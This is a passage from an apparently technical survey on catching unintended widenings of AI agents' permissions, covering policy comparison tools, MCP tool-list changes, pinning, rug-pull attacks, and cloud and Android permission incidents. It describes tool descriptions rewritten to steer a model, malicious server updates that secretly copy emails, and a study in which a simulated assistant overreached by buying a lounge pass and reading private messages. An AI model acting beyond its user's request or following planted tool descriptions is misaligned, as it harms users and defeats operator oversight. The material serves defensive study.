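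The same kind of comparison can produce better unit tests. Martin and Xie (2007), in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, used Margrave, the 2005 comparison tool, to generate tests for a single policy. Margrave needs two versions, so their program creates the second by reversing one rule's decision at a time, for example from deny to allow. Margrave then finds requests that the two versions treat differently. Each of these requests tests the reversed rule, because its result depends on that rule. Another method needs less computation because it compares each rule on its own with an empty policy, but it ignores how the rules interact.

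Martin and Xie introduced nearly 4,000 artificial faults into five policies and tried both methods on them. On average, the faster method beat random requests by 34.1% at detecting faults and the fuller one beat them by 21.1%, but the fuller one didn't finish in a reasonable time on two of the policies. The largest policy, from the conference system Continue, had 298 rules. Fifty random requests exercised less than 5% of them, while the faster method exercised 69% but needed 1,456 requests, and somebody has to confirm that the policy answers each one correctly. Dropping requests that exercised nothing new removed about 80% of the tests across the five policies and reduced fault detection by only 2.5%.

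Tests can exercise every rule and still miss the payroll edit. An attempt to export `payroll` exercises the deny rule, so a coverage report would count that rule as tested, but the test gives the same result before and after the edit. Martin and Xie also concluded that this kind of coverage was too weak a standard for choosing tests. Modern solvers allow a simpler approach. Once a comparison has produced `payroll-2026` as a witness and somebody has decided that the agent shouldn't export it, the operator can keep that export call as a permanent unit test.

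### Running both versions on the real system

A comparison of formulas covers only what somebody has translated into logic. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes ACtests, a system that instead runs the actual software with the old and new configurations and lists the requests whose results differ. ACtests creates a temporary copy of a web application that can read the production files and database. Anything it writes goes into a separate copy, and an isolated network keeps it away from live services.

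Two of the problems they found closely resemble the support agent's. In one, an administrator of the wiki program MediaWiki installed an extension containing a test file that anyone on the internet could use to run code on the server. The access rules hadn't changed, just as they don't change when a vendor adds `tickets.delete`. In the other, an administrator added database files to a website and blocked public access to names ending in `.sql`. This made the rules stricter, but one of the new files was a database dump ending in `.sql.gz`, so the public could still access it. Comparing only the access rules would have missed both problems.

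Xiang and colleagues used ACtests to compare the official versions of five web applications with 193 publicly available versions modified by other people. They found 874 changes that opened access and classed 168 of them as vulnerabilities. They reported 135 of the vulnerabilities, and maintainers had confirmed 54 by the time of the paper. For the other 706 changes, ACtests could not determine whether the newly accessible material was sensitive, so someone who knew the system would have had to decide.

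ACtests can either try every combination of known users, actions and files or replay requests from the access logs. In tests on five deployed systems, the combinations revealed every effect of the changes the researchers had planted, while replay revealed at most 80%. Trying every combination can take a long time, so ACtests skips the work a program does after its last access check, which reduced testing time by up to 98.61%. A cruder version that stopped too early found only about half of the effects in three systems and none in a fourth.

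The approach should suit agents well, because the enforcement point decides whether to allow a call before the tool runs, so a test can check the decision without issuing a refund. The support agent has only four tools, so an operator could try each one with every existing folder and a range of refund amounts. This would catch the export of `payroll-2026`, but not the export of a payroll folder created after the test.

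Last month's log probably contains refunds between 50 and 500 that the old policy refused, so replaying it under the new policy shows the approver how many would now go through. But the payroll edit shows up only if the agent tried to export one of those folders and the log recorded the refusal. Replay is generally better at finding lost permissions than new ones, because the old policy permitted most logged calls. It also can't show what the agent would have done next if a refused call had succeeded.

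### Approval, staged release and access logs

The approver of the payroll edit sees a reassuring title, a long text comparison and a row of passed tests. If the pipeline includes a semantic comparison, the approver also sees that the agent could now export `payroll-2026`. Otherwise, the approver has to notice the missing asterisk in the text comparison.

After approval, a staged release applies the new policy to a small share of the agent's sessions while the operator watches for problems. This works well for catching edits that remove too much permission, because tasks start to fail. A pure widening breaks no existing tasks, so a staged release probably won't reveal it unless the agent uses the extra permission and somebody is looking for that use. The staged release does still limit how many sessions have the extra permission.

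P-DIFF, an earlier system presented in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019), looks for this kind of use in access logs. It is designed to learn a system's rules from past requests and alert an administrator when a new request gets an unexpected result. It represents the rules as a tree of yes-or-no questions about each request. Ordinary methods for learning such trees assume that the rules never change, so P-DIFF stores a timeline of results at the end of each path. It then chooses the questions that leave the fewest switches between "permit" and "refuse" in these timelines.

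For example, suppose a log shows a refused request for page 1, a permitted request for page 2, and then the same two requests with the same results. P-DIFF gives each page its own rule, because a single rule for both pages would have to change three times to fit the log, while separate rules would not have to change at all.

P-DIFF detected 93 of 99 policy changes and raised 12 false alarms. It found all 25 changes from Wikipedia, which were the only real ones. For the other four systems, the researchers generated both the policy changes and the results in the logs. P-DIFF mostly missed changes involving things that people rarely requested. It can also trace a suspicious request back to the change that permitted it, and did so correctly in 283 of 303 cases.

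For the payroll edit, P-DIFF couldn't raise an alarm until the agent had exported a file. If the agent had never tried a payroll folder before, P-DIFF might have no rule to compare the export with and could miss it. It is still useful as a later check, since access mistakes can go unnoticed for months. ACtests, which came six years later from a team with several of the same members, makes the comparison before the release, when nobody has used the new access.

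Xiang and colleagues also cite an analysis of how administrators respond to complaints about denied access. In 38.1% of cases, the fix granted too much access. Many unintended widenings may therefore start as hurried repairs of a policy that was too strict.

### Language models as policy authors

Language models now draft many policies, including some of the Cedar policies that AWS customers use to control what their agents can do. A few experiments measure how often these drafts are correct. The results are relevant to edits because a model that misinterprets a request can widen an agent's permissions even when the person wanted a narrow change.

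*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 in early 2025. In the first task, the model wrote an AWS policy for each of 100 lists of requests to allow or deny. All 100 policies were valid, and on average they gave the right result for 83.82% of the listed requests. However, each list had 30 to 150 requests to allow and only 5 to 20 to deny, so a policy that permitted everything would score about 88% on a list in the middle of those ranges. The average score therefore doesn't show how well the model handled denials.

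In the second task, GPT-4 wrote policies from loose descriptions of 47 existing ones. Most were incomparable with the originals, meaning that each version permitted something the other refused, and the researchers found on manual inspection that the model's policies were too broad. The model did much better when they replaced the loose descriptions with a structured notation. The loose descriptions therefore caused many of the errors, and a better model can't fully make up for a request that leaves out what the policy should refuse.

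AutoCedar, a newer system, tries to settle the meaning of a request before a model writes the policy. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) divide a requirements document into small conditions that a reviewer approves one at a time. The program combines these into "floors", which contain requests that the policy must permit, and "ceilings", which set the most it may permit. A solver then checks the model's policy against both. If the policy goes above a ceiling, the model receives an instruction to tighten it and an example of a request that the policy wrongly permits.

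AutoCedar was tested on 200 written requirements that each already had a correct policy. The model GPT-6-Luna produced an exactly equivalent policy in 132 cases when it worked directly from the requirement and in 178 cases when it worked within AutoCedar. In three cases AutoCedar didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were wrong. The solver worked correctly in these cases, but the floors or ceilings it checked against were based on a misreading of the requirement. Of the 19 policies, 17 permitted something that the correct policy refused.

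In these tests, another language model approved the conditions. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet measured how well people approve them. They did ask 14 people which of two policy excerpts handled a request better, and the participants chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. Those answers measure preference, so they don't show whether the participants would have noticed a faulty policy.

The ceilings could also help with later edits. If someone had approved a ceiling that excludes exports from folders starting with `payroll`, the shortened pattern would fail the check. AutoCedar also records which sentence each condition came from, so correcting one requirement withdraws approval only from the conditions it affects. The reviewer can then focus on those, while the solver checks the new policy against everything else the reviewer had approved.

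### Deny rules that block too much or nothing

Deny rules are hard to write from prose for a different reason. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (October 2026), Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked deny rules that one of them and three language models had written from the descriptions of five public policies. The models didn't see the formal rules. The researchers then tried every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy, to find any that the policy grants but the deny rule would block.

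The most informative cases are sentences that explicitly state a restriction, usually with the word "only". All of these sentences came from two of the five policies.

| Author of the deny rules | Rules written from explicit restrictions | Rules that block something the policy grants |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher | 23 | 16 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 18 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 22 (58%) |
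| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 23 (66%) |

One description states that only the sales department can send, view or search invoices. A deny rule that followed this sentence literally would block everybody else, including auditors, whom another part of the same policy allows to read invoices. The word "only" applied to one subsection, but the sentence doesn't show this. Of the wrongly blocked requests that the researchers could trace, 97% were permitted by a rule other than the one the deny rule's author was reading. Using any of the four sets of deny rules unchecked would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything that the two policies grant.

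These mistakes narrow a policy rather than widen it, but they lead to complaints about denied access, which people then resolve in a hurry. An auditor who suddenly can't open an invoice needs a fix that day, and the quickest one is to delete the deny rule, which may also have been blocking people who shouldn't see invoices.

Another 12 of the models' 113 rules covered no request. One restricted "registered private receivers", but every private receiver in the data was unregistered. Such a rule looks protective but blocks nothing. Someone who intended to forbid something can catch the mistake with a semantic comparison, which will show that the policy versions before and after adding the rule are equivalent.

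### People who write their own rules

Rules that people write for themselves may protect them less than expected. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

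One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group set four standing rules beforehand, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
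|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and the model's review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan first assigned participants at random but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

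The rules weren't especially permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133 at a prompt. Part of the high approval rate could be a selection effect, since people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. Even so, the standing-rules group let through more of the seven actions overall.

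An agent's permit set can understate its authority because it leaves out calls that need approval. Most of these participants had written a policy with a narrow permit set, yet the agent still did most of what it shouldn't have. If an edit moves a call from "refuse" to "ask", the approvals that follow may protect less than the reviewer expects. Yan's study doesn't test edits directly, though, because the rules stayed the same throughout the simulated day.

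### Who notices a bad edit

Catching a faulty edit requires reading a policy accurately. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) tested how well language models do this on 587 AWS policies from the Quacky dataset, which consists of 41 policies from online forums, plus altered versions of them. For each policy, a model predicted whether AWS would allow or deny 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were right between 59.1% and 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

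The same models did far better at a task that looks harder, which was to explain a policy in words and then, in a fresh session, rebuild it from the explanation alone. Most of the reasoning models produced an equivalent policy 86.4% to 93.7% of the time, but a Claude model did so only 36% of the time. A detailed explanation can repeat the policy almost line by line, so a model may be able to rebuild the policy without working out what it permits. A fluent explanation of an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood the edit's effect.

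These were 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. But an operator has little reason to rely on a model's prediction about a single call, because sending that call to a test copy of the enforcement point gives the exact answer.

The researchers' own tool, PolicySummarizer, uses a model only to make a result readable. It first computes the exact set of resources that one policy version permits and the other doesn't, and writes it as a text pattern. For a policy that shares one album's songs and lyrics, the exact pattern had over 4,000 characters, and a model reduced it to one short line. The tool then counts how many names match both the short and exact patterns. If the two don't agree closely enough, it shows the exact one.

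This last check is necessary. In 346 pairs of policies, the altered version permitted something that the original refused. The model produced a valid short description of the new access for 340 of these pairs, and 298 of the descriptions were exactly right for names up to the maximum length tested. But 25 had essentially nothing in common with the actual new access, so an approver who saw only those descriptions would have judged the wrong change.

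The study compared PolicySummarizer with a baseline in which the same model guessed the general pattern from 1,000 permitted requests generated by a solver. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, those guesses averaged 0.322. They averaged 0.889 when the 1,000 examples came from PolicySummarizer's exact pattern instead. The study didn't test summaries that a model writes directly from the policy text.

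Vatsa, Hall and Eiers also tested 41 people who reported moderate experience with AWS, mostly recruited through software engineering and academic networks. The participants first worked from the policy text, then repeated the same tasks with PolicySummarizer.

| Task | Correct with the policy text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything that an overly broad policy permits | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
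| Name a permitted path outside the intended storage folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| Recognise that a rewritten policy adds no access | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Recognise that a rewritten policy removes no access | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

The last two tasks resemble reviewing a pull request, but they measure only false alarms because the two versions of the policy were equivalent. A participant who always answered "nothing changed" would have scored perfectly. The results show that people reading policy text often see changes that aren't there, but not how often they would miss the payroll edit.

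The first two tasks come closer to that question, although they involve a single policy and no edit. Given only the policy text, 12 of the 41 participants couldn't name one path that the broad rule exposed. They knew they were auditing the policy, so a busy colleague approving a request called "Tidy export rules" might well do worse. PolicySummarizer's improvement on this task was too small to be statistically reliable. Its other gains were large, and the researchers estimate that practice from seeing each policy twice is unlikely to explain them.

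None of these experiments gave people or models a series of edits to an agent's permissions and counted how many widenings they missed. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. It could mix edits like the payroll one with harmless cleanups, then show some reviewers only the changed text and others the changed text and a witness. The witness group would probably catch more widenings, and knowing how many more would help an operator decide whether human approval is enough without a semantic comparison.

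## Tools and permissions that change after they were approved

When the vendor of the support agent's ticket system adds a `tickets.delete` tool, the existing `tickets.*` rule already lets the agent call it, and there is no pull request for anyone to object to.

### Comparing tool lists as well as policies

A semantic comparison looks for a call that satisfies $F_{P'} \land \lnot F_P$. The vendor's release doesn't change the policy, so $P'$ equals $P$ and the formula becomes $F_P \land \lnot F_P$, which no call can satisfy, so the solver correctly reports no difference.

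The comparison finds the new tool once it includes the tool list. Let $E_T$ be true for any call that the tools in list $T$ can carry out, meaning that the tool is on the list and the arguments fit its format. The calls that get through are those that satisfy $F_P \land E_T$. When the list changes from $T$ to $T'$, the release is a widening if some call satisfies

$$(F_P \land E_{T'}) \land \lnot (F_P \land E_T),$$

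which simplifies to

$$F_P \land E_{T'} \land \lnot E_T.$$

An agent has gained authority if the policy permits a call that only the new tools can carry out. A call to `tickets.delete` with any ticket number is one example.

The formula also catches new arguments. Suppose the vendor adds an optional `bcc` argument to `tickets.reply`, so that the agent can copy a reply to any address. The tool's name is the same, but a call with a `bcc` address doesn't fit the old format, so it satisfies the formula. (MCP tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, which accepts unlisted arguments unless the schema forbids them. A comparison that followed this default would treat `bcc` as already allowed, so the checker should count only the arguments that a definition lists.)

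Cedar's comparison command accepts only one schema. To work around this, the operator can add a rule to the old policy that denies every tool missing from the old tool list, then compare the result with the current policy under the new schema. The command should then report that `tickets.delete` has become available.

Replacing `tickets.*` with the exact names `tickets.read` and `tickets.reply` is simpler still. The enforcement point then refuses `tickets.delete` until somebody adds a rule for it. But exact names don't help with the `bcc` argument, or with a vendor that replaces a tool and keeps its name.

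### How a client learns that a server's tools have changed

An operator needs to know when the list has changed so they can rerun the comparison. The client, the part of the agent's host program that talks to an MCP server, can fetch the list again or subscribe to notices of changes.

Each tool list comes with a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which the client can reuse the list. McCaffrey (2026) proposed these lifetimes in *SEP-2549*, partly because many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long connections needed for notices of tool changes. The lifetime is only an estimate, and a server may change its tools before the lifetime ends, so a checker should fetch a fresh list and ignore any saved copy.

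A client that wants to learn of tool changes sooner opens a long-lived stream and requests notices about tools. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids a server from sending any type of notice the client hasn't requested. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this opt-in stream among the changes since the previous version, so a client that moves to the new version without subscribing will get no notices.

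The notice that a Model Context Protocol server sends when its tools change contains no details of the change. In an example from the protocol's developer documentation, a server changes a tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it" and then disables the tool. The server sends the same message for both changes as it would for a new tool. To find out what changed, the client has to fetch the new list of tools and compare it with the old one.

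Model Context Protocol's current rules for tools don't require a client to make that comparison, show the result to anyone or ask for fresh approval. They recommend, but don't require, that servers that support the notice send it. They also recommend that applications show which tools the model can use and let a person refuse calls. These rules date from July 2026, and the next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Older versions will remain in use for some time, since the standard sets no date for retiring them, as *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) points out.

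A tool list can also grow without a new release. Servers may return different tools depending on the request's credentials, so giving the agent's token a broader scope could make `tickets.delete` appear. The checker needs to use the agent's own credentials and run again whenever they change.

Clients differ in how they handle the notice. Anthropic says Claude Code refreshes the server's tools automatically. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification* (Sørnes, 2025) made the code editor Zed do the same, so users no longer need to restart a server to find its new tools. In the forum thread *MCP*, a user reports that the editor Cursor ignores the notice until the session restarts.

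People in that thread have good reasons for wanting faster updates. Some servers, for example, offer only a login tool until the user logs in. But the refresh gives the model new tools even though nobody has decided that it should have them, and a client that ignores the notice does the same thing one session later. If a Claude Code user has allowed every tool from the ticket server, the agent could call `tickets.delete` without a prompt.

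### Pinning the approved definition

Pinning puts a decision back into this process. mcp-warden, a tool for checking MCP servers, does it in four steps:

1. The program collects the server's tool definitions, writes them in a standard form and computes a hash, which is a short code that changes if any part of the text changes.
2. A person approves the definitions, and the program records the approval in a signed file.
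3. Whenever somebody proposes a code change, the program collects the definitions again. If they differ from the approved ones, the build fails.
4. A person reviews the difference and, if it is acceptable, approves the new definitions.

The program also sorts the differences by type, so a reviewer can see that an argument format has become looser, for example because a required argument is now optional. This is more useful than learning only that two hashes don't match.

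A remote server can change between two builds, so the enforcement point should repeat the check on each tool list it passes to the model. The check should cover whole definitions, because an approval dialog may show only a tool's name and a short summary, while the model reads the full description and the notes on every argument. In a tiny test in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project by jkelly-dev1, pinning only what the dialog had shown caught one of eight changes.

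Most alarms about changed tool descriptions come from ordinary updates. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends checking whether the server's version number changed too. If it did, the update goes into a queue for approval, and if it didn't, somebody should investigate at once. This is a sensible way to decide what is urgent, but a malicious vendor can easily raise the version number too, so the queued updates still need a real review.

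A pin can block a remote server's new version but can't make the server go back to the old one, so the support agent may be unable to answer tickets until somebody has reviewed the update.

### Signed definitions and fresh approval

A hash shows that a definition changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP in which the vendor signs each definition. The definition includes a version number and a list of the permissions that the tool needs. When a client receives one, it checks the signature with the vendor's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then looks up the version that the user approved:

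- If the tool is new or has a newer version, the client asks for approval.
- If the version is the same but the contents differ, the client records possible tampering and asks for approval again.
- If the version is older, the client logs a warning and leaves the decision to the operator's policy.

After this check, the client saves the version, hash and permissions as the approved ones. In the sample code, it does this even for an older version unless the operator has added a rule against it. An attacker could therefore bring back a version with a flaw that the vendor has since fixed.

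The signature stops an outsider from impersonating the vendor, and the list of permissions is easier for the user to judge than a page of changed text. But the vendor writes that list, and the signature doesn't prove that it is true. MCP definitions can already include notes on how a tool behaves, and clients must treat those notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. The listed permissions limit the tool only if its credentials match them.

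Asking for approval again also relies on the person to notice excessive authority. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules approved about two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw in prompts. A request to "approve version 1.5" would probably work no better, but "this update lets the agent delete tickets" might.

### When the behavior changes and the definition doesn't

Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them, while still labeled version 1.0. If the vendor changes only the code on its server, the tool's definition keeps the same hash and a valid signature, so the check above would accept it.

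They suggest that the signed definition also include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. The hash would reveal that the service had begun accepting a new kind of request, but not that it had changed how it handles existing kinds.

The enforcement point has the same limitation because it can inspect a call's name and arguments but not what the tool does with them. The table shows how each defense would handle four changes to the ticket server.

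| Vendor's change | Compare policies only | Compare policies and tool lists | Pin whole definitions | Check each call against exact tool names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add `tickets.delete` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Add a `bcc` argument to `tickets.reply` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed, unless the rule lists the arguments |
| Rewrite a description to steer the model | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
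| Send a copy of every reply to another company | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Rewriting a tool's description changes which permitted calls the model is likely to make, but doesn't enlarge the permit set. Checking each call still limits the damage, since the enforcement point will block a payroll export whatever led the model to request it.

To prevent the secret copies, the operator has to restrict the server itself. If the operator runs the server, they can pin the version of its code and block its connections to everything except the ticket system. With a remote server, they control only the data and credentials they send to it. A token that can't delete tickets would at least stop a changed `tickets.reply` from deleting any.

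### How often deployed tools change

The official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, doesn't store tool definitions. Studies of it can therefore measure only changes to a server's entry, such as its short description, software packages or web address.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed at least one of these three things. For 40.6%, some of the change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. This figure counts any rewording of a description, which was by far the most common kind of change. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of these were routine migrations, but clients that had already installed the servers got no notice. A pin should include the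 server's address as well as its tools.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that about 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. About a quarter changed at least once in the 89 days. Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out every server with only one version. When those are included, 21% of servers in the registry changed, which is closer to Bharti's result.

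A small share of servers also accounted for most of the changes, with 5% of servers making up 61% of them. Because the same servers keep changing, extrapolating from the daily rate gives 36% of entries changing in a month, about three times the true figure. New servers change most often. Among those that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

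Only *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools themselves, by installing successive versions of 515 servers from npm, a public collection of software packages. By the latest version, more than half of the original tools had changed or disappeared.

| Study | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry servers with more than one version | September 2025 to August 2026 | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address |
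| Bharti | 19,099 registry servers | 30 April to 28 July 2026 | 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days |
| Liu and colleagues | 515 servers with 9,273 versions | Each server's published history | 32.5% of the original tools modified, 22.1% removed |

None of these studies counted how many changes gave an agent new powers, but many probably did. In the npm packages, the two dominant kinds of change were adding tools and rewording tool descriptions. Servers on a hosting platform more often changed their arguments, for example by adding optional ones like `bcc`. Bharti looked at 861 servers whose descriptions state how many tools they have. The number went up 248 times and down only 17 times, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. These counts come from the publishers, and not every new tool matters. Adding time zone conversion to a clock server is harmless, but a new tool for deleting tickets from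 a ticket system might be a threat.

At Bharti's rate, an operator with 20 servers would see two or three changed registry entries a month. Tool definitions could change more or less often than registry entries, but reviewing about that many changes seems manageable, especially if the operator avoids brand-new servers.

These reviews also protect ordinary work. Liu and colleagues used language models to make realistic updates to 123 servers, and GPT-5.4's task scores fell by 13.7% on the updated versions. In one case, an update added two optional price limits to a train-ticket tool, and the model set both to zero and found no trains.

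### Demonstrations and confirmed cases

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool becomes malicious after a user has approved it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a rug pull with a harmless-looking tool that later changed its description and made the agent misuse a messaging service. PolicyLayer, which sells security controls for agents, looked for a publicly named victim of such a change and had found none by April 2026. Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones.

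In 2025, the security company Check Point found that Cursor, a widely used MCP client, tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the name of the server's entry in a configuration file. If somebody later changed what that entry ran, Cursor didn't ask for approval again. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in version 1.3 by requiring new approval whenever an entry changes. The discovery doesn't show that anyone had exploited the flaw.

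The npm package `postmark-mcp` was used in a real attack. It let agents send email through a service called Postmark, though Postmark hadn't made it. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that a new version secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. PolicyLayer doesn't class this as a rug pull, because it treats the package as already compromised when people first installed it. But Koi Security found that the fifteen earlier versions were clean, so anyone who installed one of those and then updated got a malicious change after approval.

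Pinning the tool's definition wouldn't have helped, because the malicious code added the extra recipient inside the server, after the agent had made a normal call. Pinning the package version would have kept the clean code in place until somebody chose to update, and a review of the new code might then have caught the added line.

### Policies that the cloud provider edits

Cloud customers have had a similar problem for years. AWS writes "managed policies" that customers can attach to their users and roles but can't edit. When AWS changes a policy, the change applies to every customer who uses it. According to AWS's documentation, its services add permissions to these policies when they launch new features, but don't remove any, to avoid breaking existing work. The changes therefore nearly always widen access.

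AWS, for example, adds permissions to its `ReadOnlyAccess` policy as it launches new services. An agent with this policy can read more kinds of data each year even if its operator changes nothing. The operator's files contain only the policy's name, so comparing versions of them shows no difference, as with `tickets.*`.

MAMIP, an independent project by the cloud engineer Victor Grenu, tracks these edits by regularly saving AWS's managed policies in a public code repository, where anyone can compare two versions. Google Cloud publishes a log of changes to its ready-made roles. An archive shows an edit only once it is live, as with the 2021 change to AWS's support role. A customer can still run `CheckNoNewAccess` on the versions saved before and after the edit to find out whether it added access.

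A customer who wants to decide on changes before they take effect can copy the managed policy and attach the copy, which AWS won't edit. This is a form of pinning and has the same drawback, since the customer has to add permissions for new features by hand.

### Android permissions after an update

Early versions of Android required people to approve all of an app's permissions when they installed it, and to approve again if an update needed more. Even so, *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) found that apps tended to use more permissions over time, and that a growing share of popular apps requested permissions they didn't need. Android's own list of permissions also grew, mostly to cover new hardware features rather than to divide existing permissions more finely.

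Android 6.0 later let people decide about permissions while using an app, but each prompt covered a group of related permissions. If somebody had let an app read their contacts, an update could add permission to change those contacts, and Android would grant it without another prompt. Approving one permission in effect approved any others in its group that the app requested later.

Updates to Android itself created a problem even more like the `tickets.delete` one. In *Upgrading Your Android, Elevating My Malware*, Xing, Pan and colleagues (2014) showed that an app could request a permission that didn't exist yet in the phone's version of Android. When the owner upgraded to a version that had it, Android granted the permission without asking the owner. The researchers found six flaws of this general type in the program that manages Android apps, and confirmed them in all official versions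 of the time and in more than 3,000 versions customized by phone makers.

A request for permission to use a tool that doesn't exist yet looks harmless at first. Approving `tickets.*` carries the same risk, because the wildcard also covers `tickets.delete` if the vendor releases that tool later. A policy editor could keep the convenience of wildcards by expanding `tickets.*` into a list of the tools that exist at the time of approval. Tools added later would then need their own approval.

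## Cloud incidents in which access was wider than intended

Cloud companies and their customers were making permission mistakes long before language models had tools. Public accounts of some of these mistakes are detailed enough to work out which check would have flagged them. An edit widened what an existing role or key could do at AWS in 2021 and among Google's customers in a problem that became public in 2026. Microsoft and AWS have also given credentials or filters too broad a scope. The 2019 Capital One breach is different because the role involved seems to have been too broad from the start.

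### File access in AWS's support policy

Every AWS account contains a role that AWS's support systems use to diagnose the customer's problems. AWS writes the policy for this role, and customers can't change or remove it, as Check Point's *Leave It to The Machine* points out. In December 2021 AWS published a new version of the policy that included `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read the contents of stored files. Eiers and colleagues used this edit to test their counting method.

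The permission was in place for a little over eight and a half hours, from 23:48 UTC on December 21 until 08:23 the next morning (AWS, 2021). AWS calls the addition inadvertent but doesn't say who approved it or how the company learned of it. Outsiders could see the change because AWS publishes these policies, and JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies* describes a security team that was following it on December 22. AWS fixed the problem by restoring the previous version. The corrected policy that Eiers and colleagues counted includes the other new actions, so AWS presumably added those back later.

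AWS says that nobody used the permission or could have used it. Only its support systems can take on the role, and those systems have no function for reading stored files. Here the permission arrived before any tool that could use it, the reverse of the `tickets.delete` case. It was still worth removing because a later release of the support software could have used it. Customers can't inspect the support systems, but those who kept logs of access to their files could check that the role hadn't read any.

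The new permission was easy to see in a text comparison but harder to notice among all the others. Eiers and colleagues counted 22 other actions added in the same edit, and a single update to this policy on August 19, 2026 added 217 permissions, according to AWS's documentation. `CheckNoNewAccess` would return `FAIL` for both edits, as it would for any routine addition, so the reviewer couldn't have learned from the result alone that one of them was a mistake. A fixed rule that the support policy may never grant read access to customers' files would have blocked this permission and allowed the other additions. AWS promised "additional safeguards" against accidental grants of access to data, which may well include such a rule, but it didn't describe them.

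### Google keys that began to work for Gemini

A Google Cloud API key is a short string that a program sends with each request so that Google can bill the right customer's project. For over a decade, Google told developers that these keys weren't secret. Its instructions for adding a map to a website told them to paste the key into the page, where any visitor could read it.

In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon showed how a key published on a website could become sensitive years later. If someone on the project's team switched on the API for Gemini, Google's family of language models, every unrestricted key in the project began to work for Gemini too. Google gave no warning, and new keys were unrestricted by default. Anyone who copied the key from the website could then run Gemini at the owner's expense and read files the owner had uploaded to it.

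The key's settings didn't change when a developer switched on Gemini. They already allowed every service that the project had switched on, just as `tickets.*` allows every tool that the ticket vendor offers. The developer, perhaps working on a prototype, had approved a new service for the team and probably wasn't thinking about an old key on the company's contact page. This is worse than the `tickets.delete` example in one respect, because the new authority went to anybody who had visited the website rather than only to the operator's own agent. A checker can't detect this exposure from the key's settings, because they don't record where people have put the key.

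Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a large public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's own keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and Gemini accepted it when the researchers tried it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Quokka found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, though that figure doesn't show how many of them worked for Gemini. A smaller search by the company CloudSEK found 32 keys in 22 popular apps, and ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) says these keys could be used to reach Gemini.

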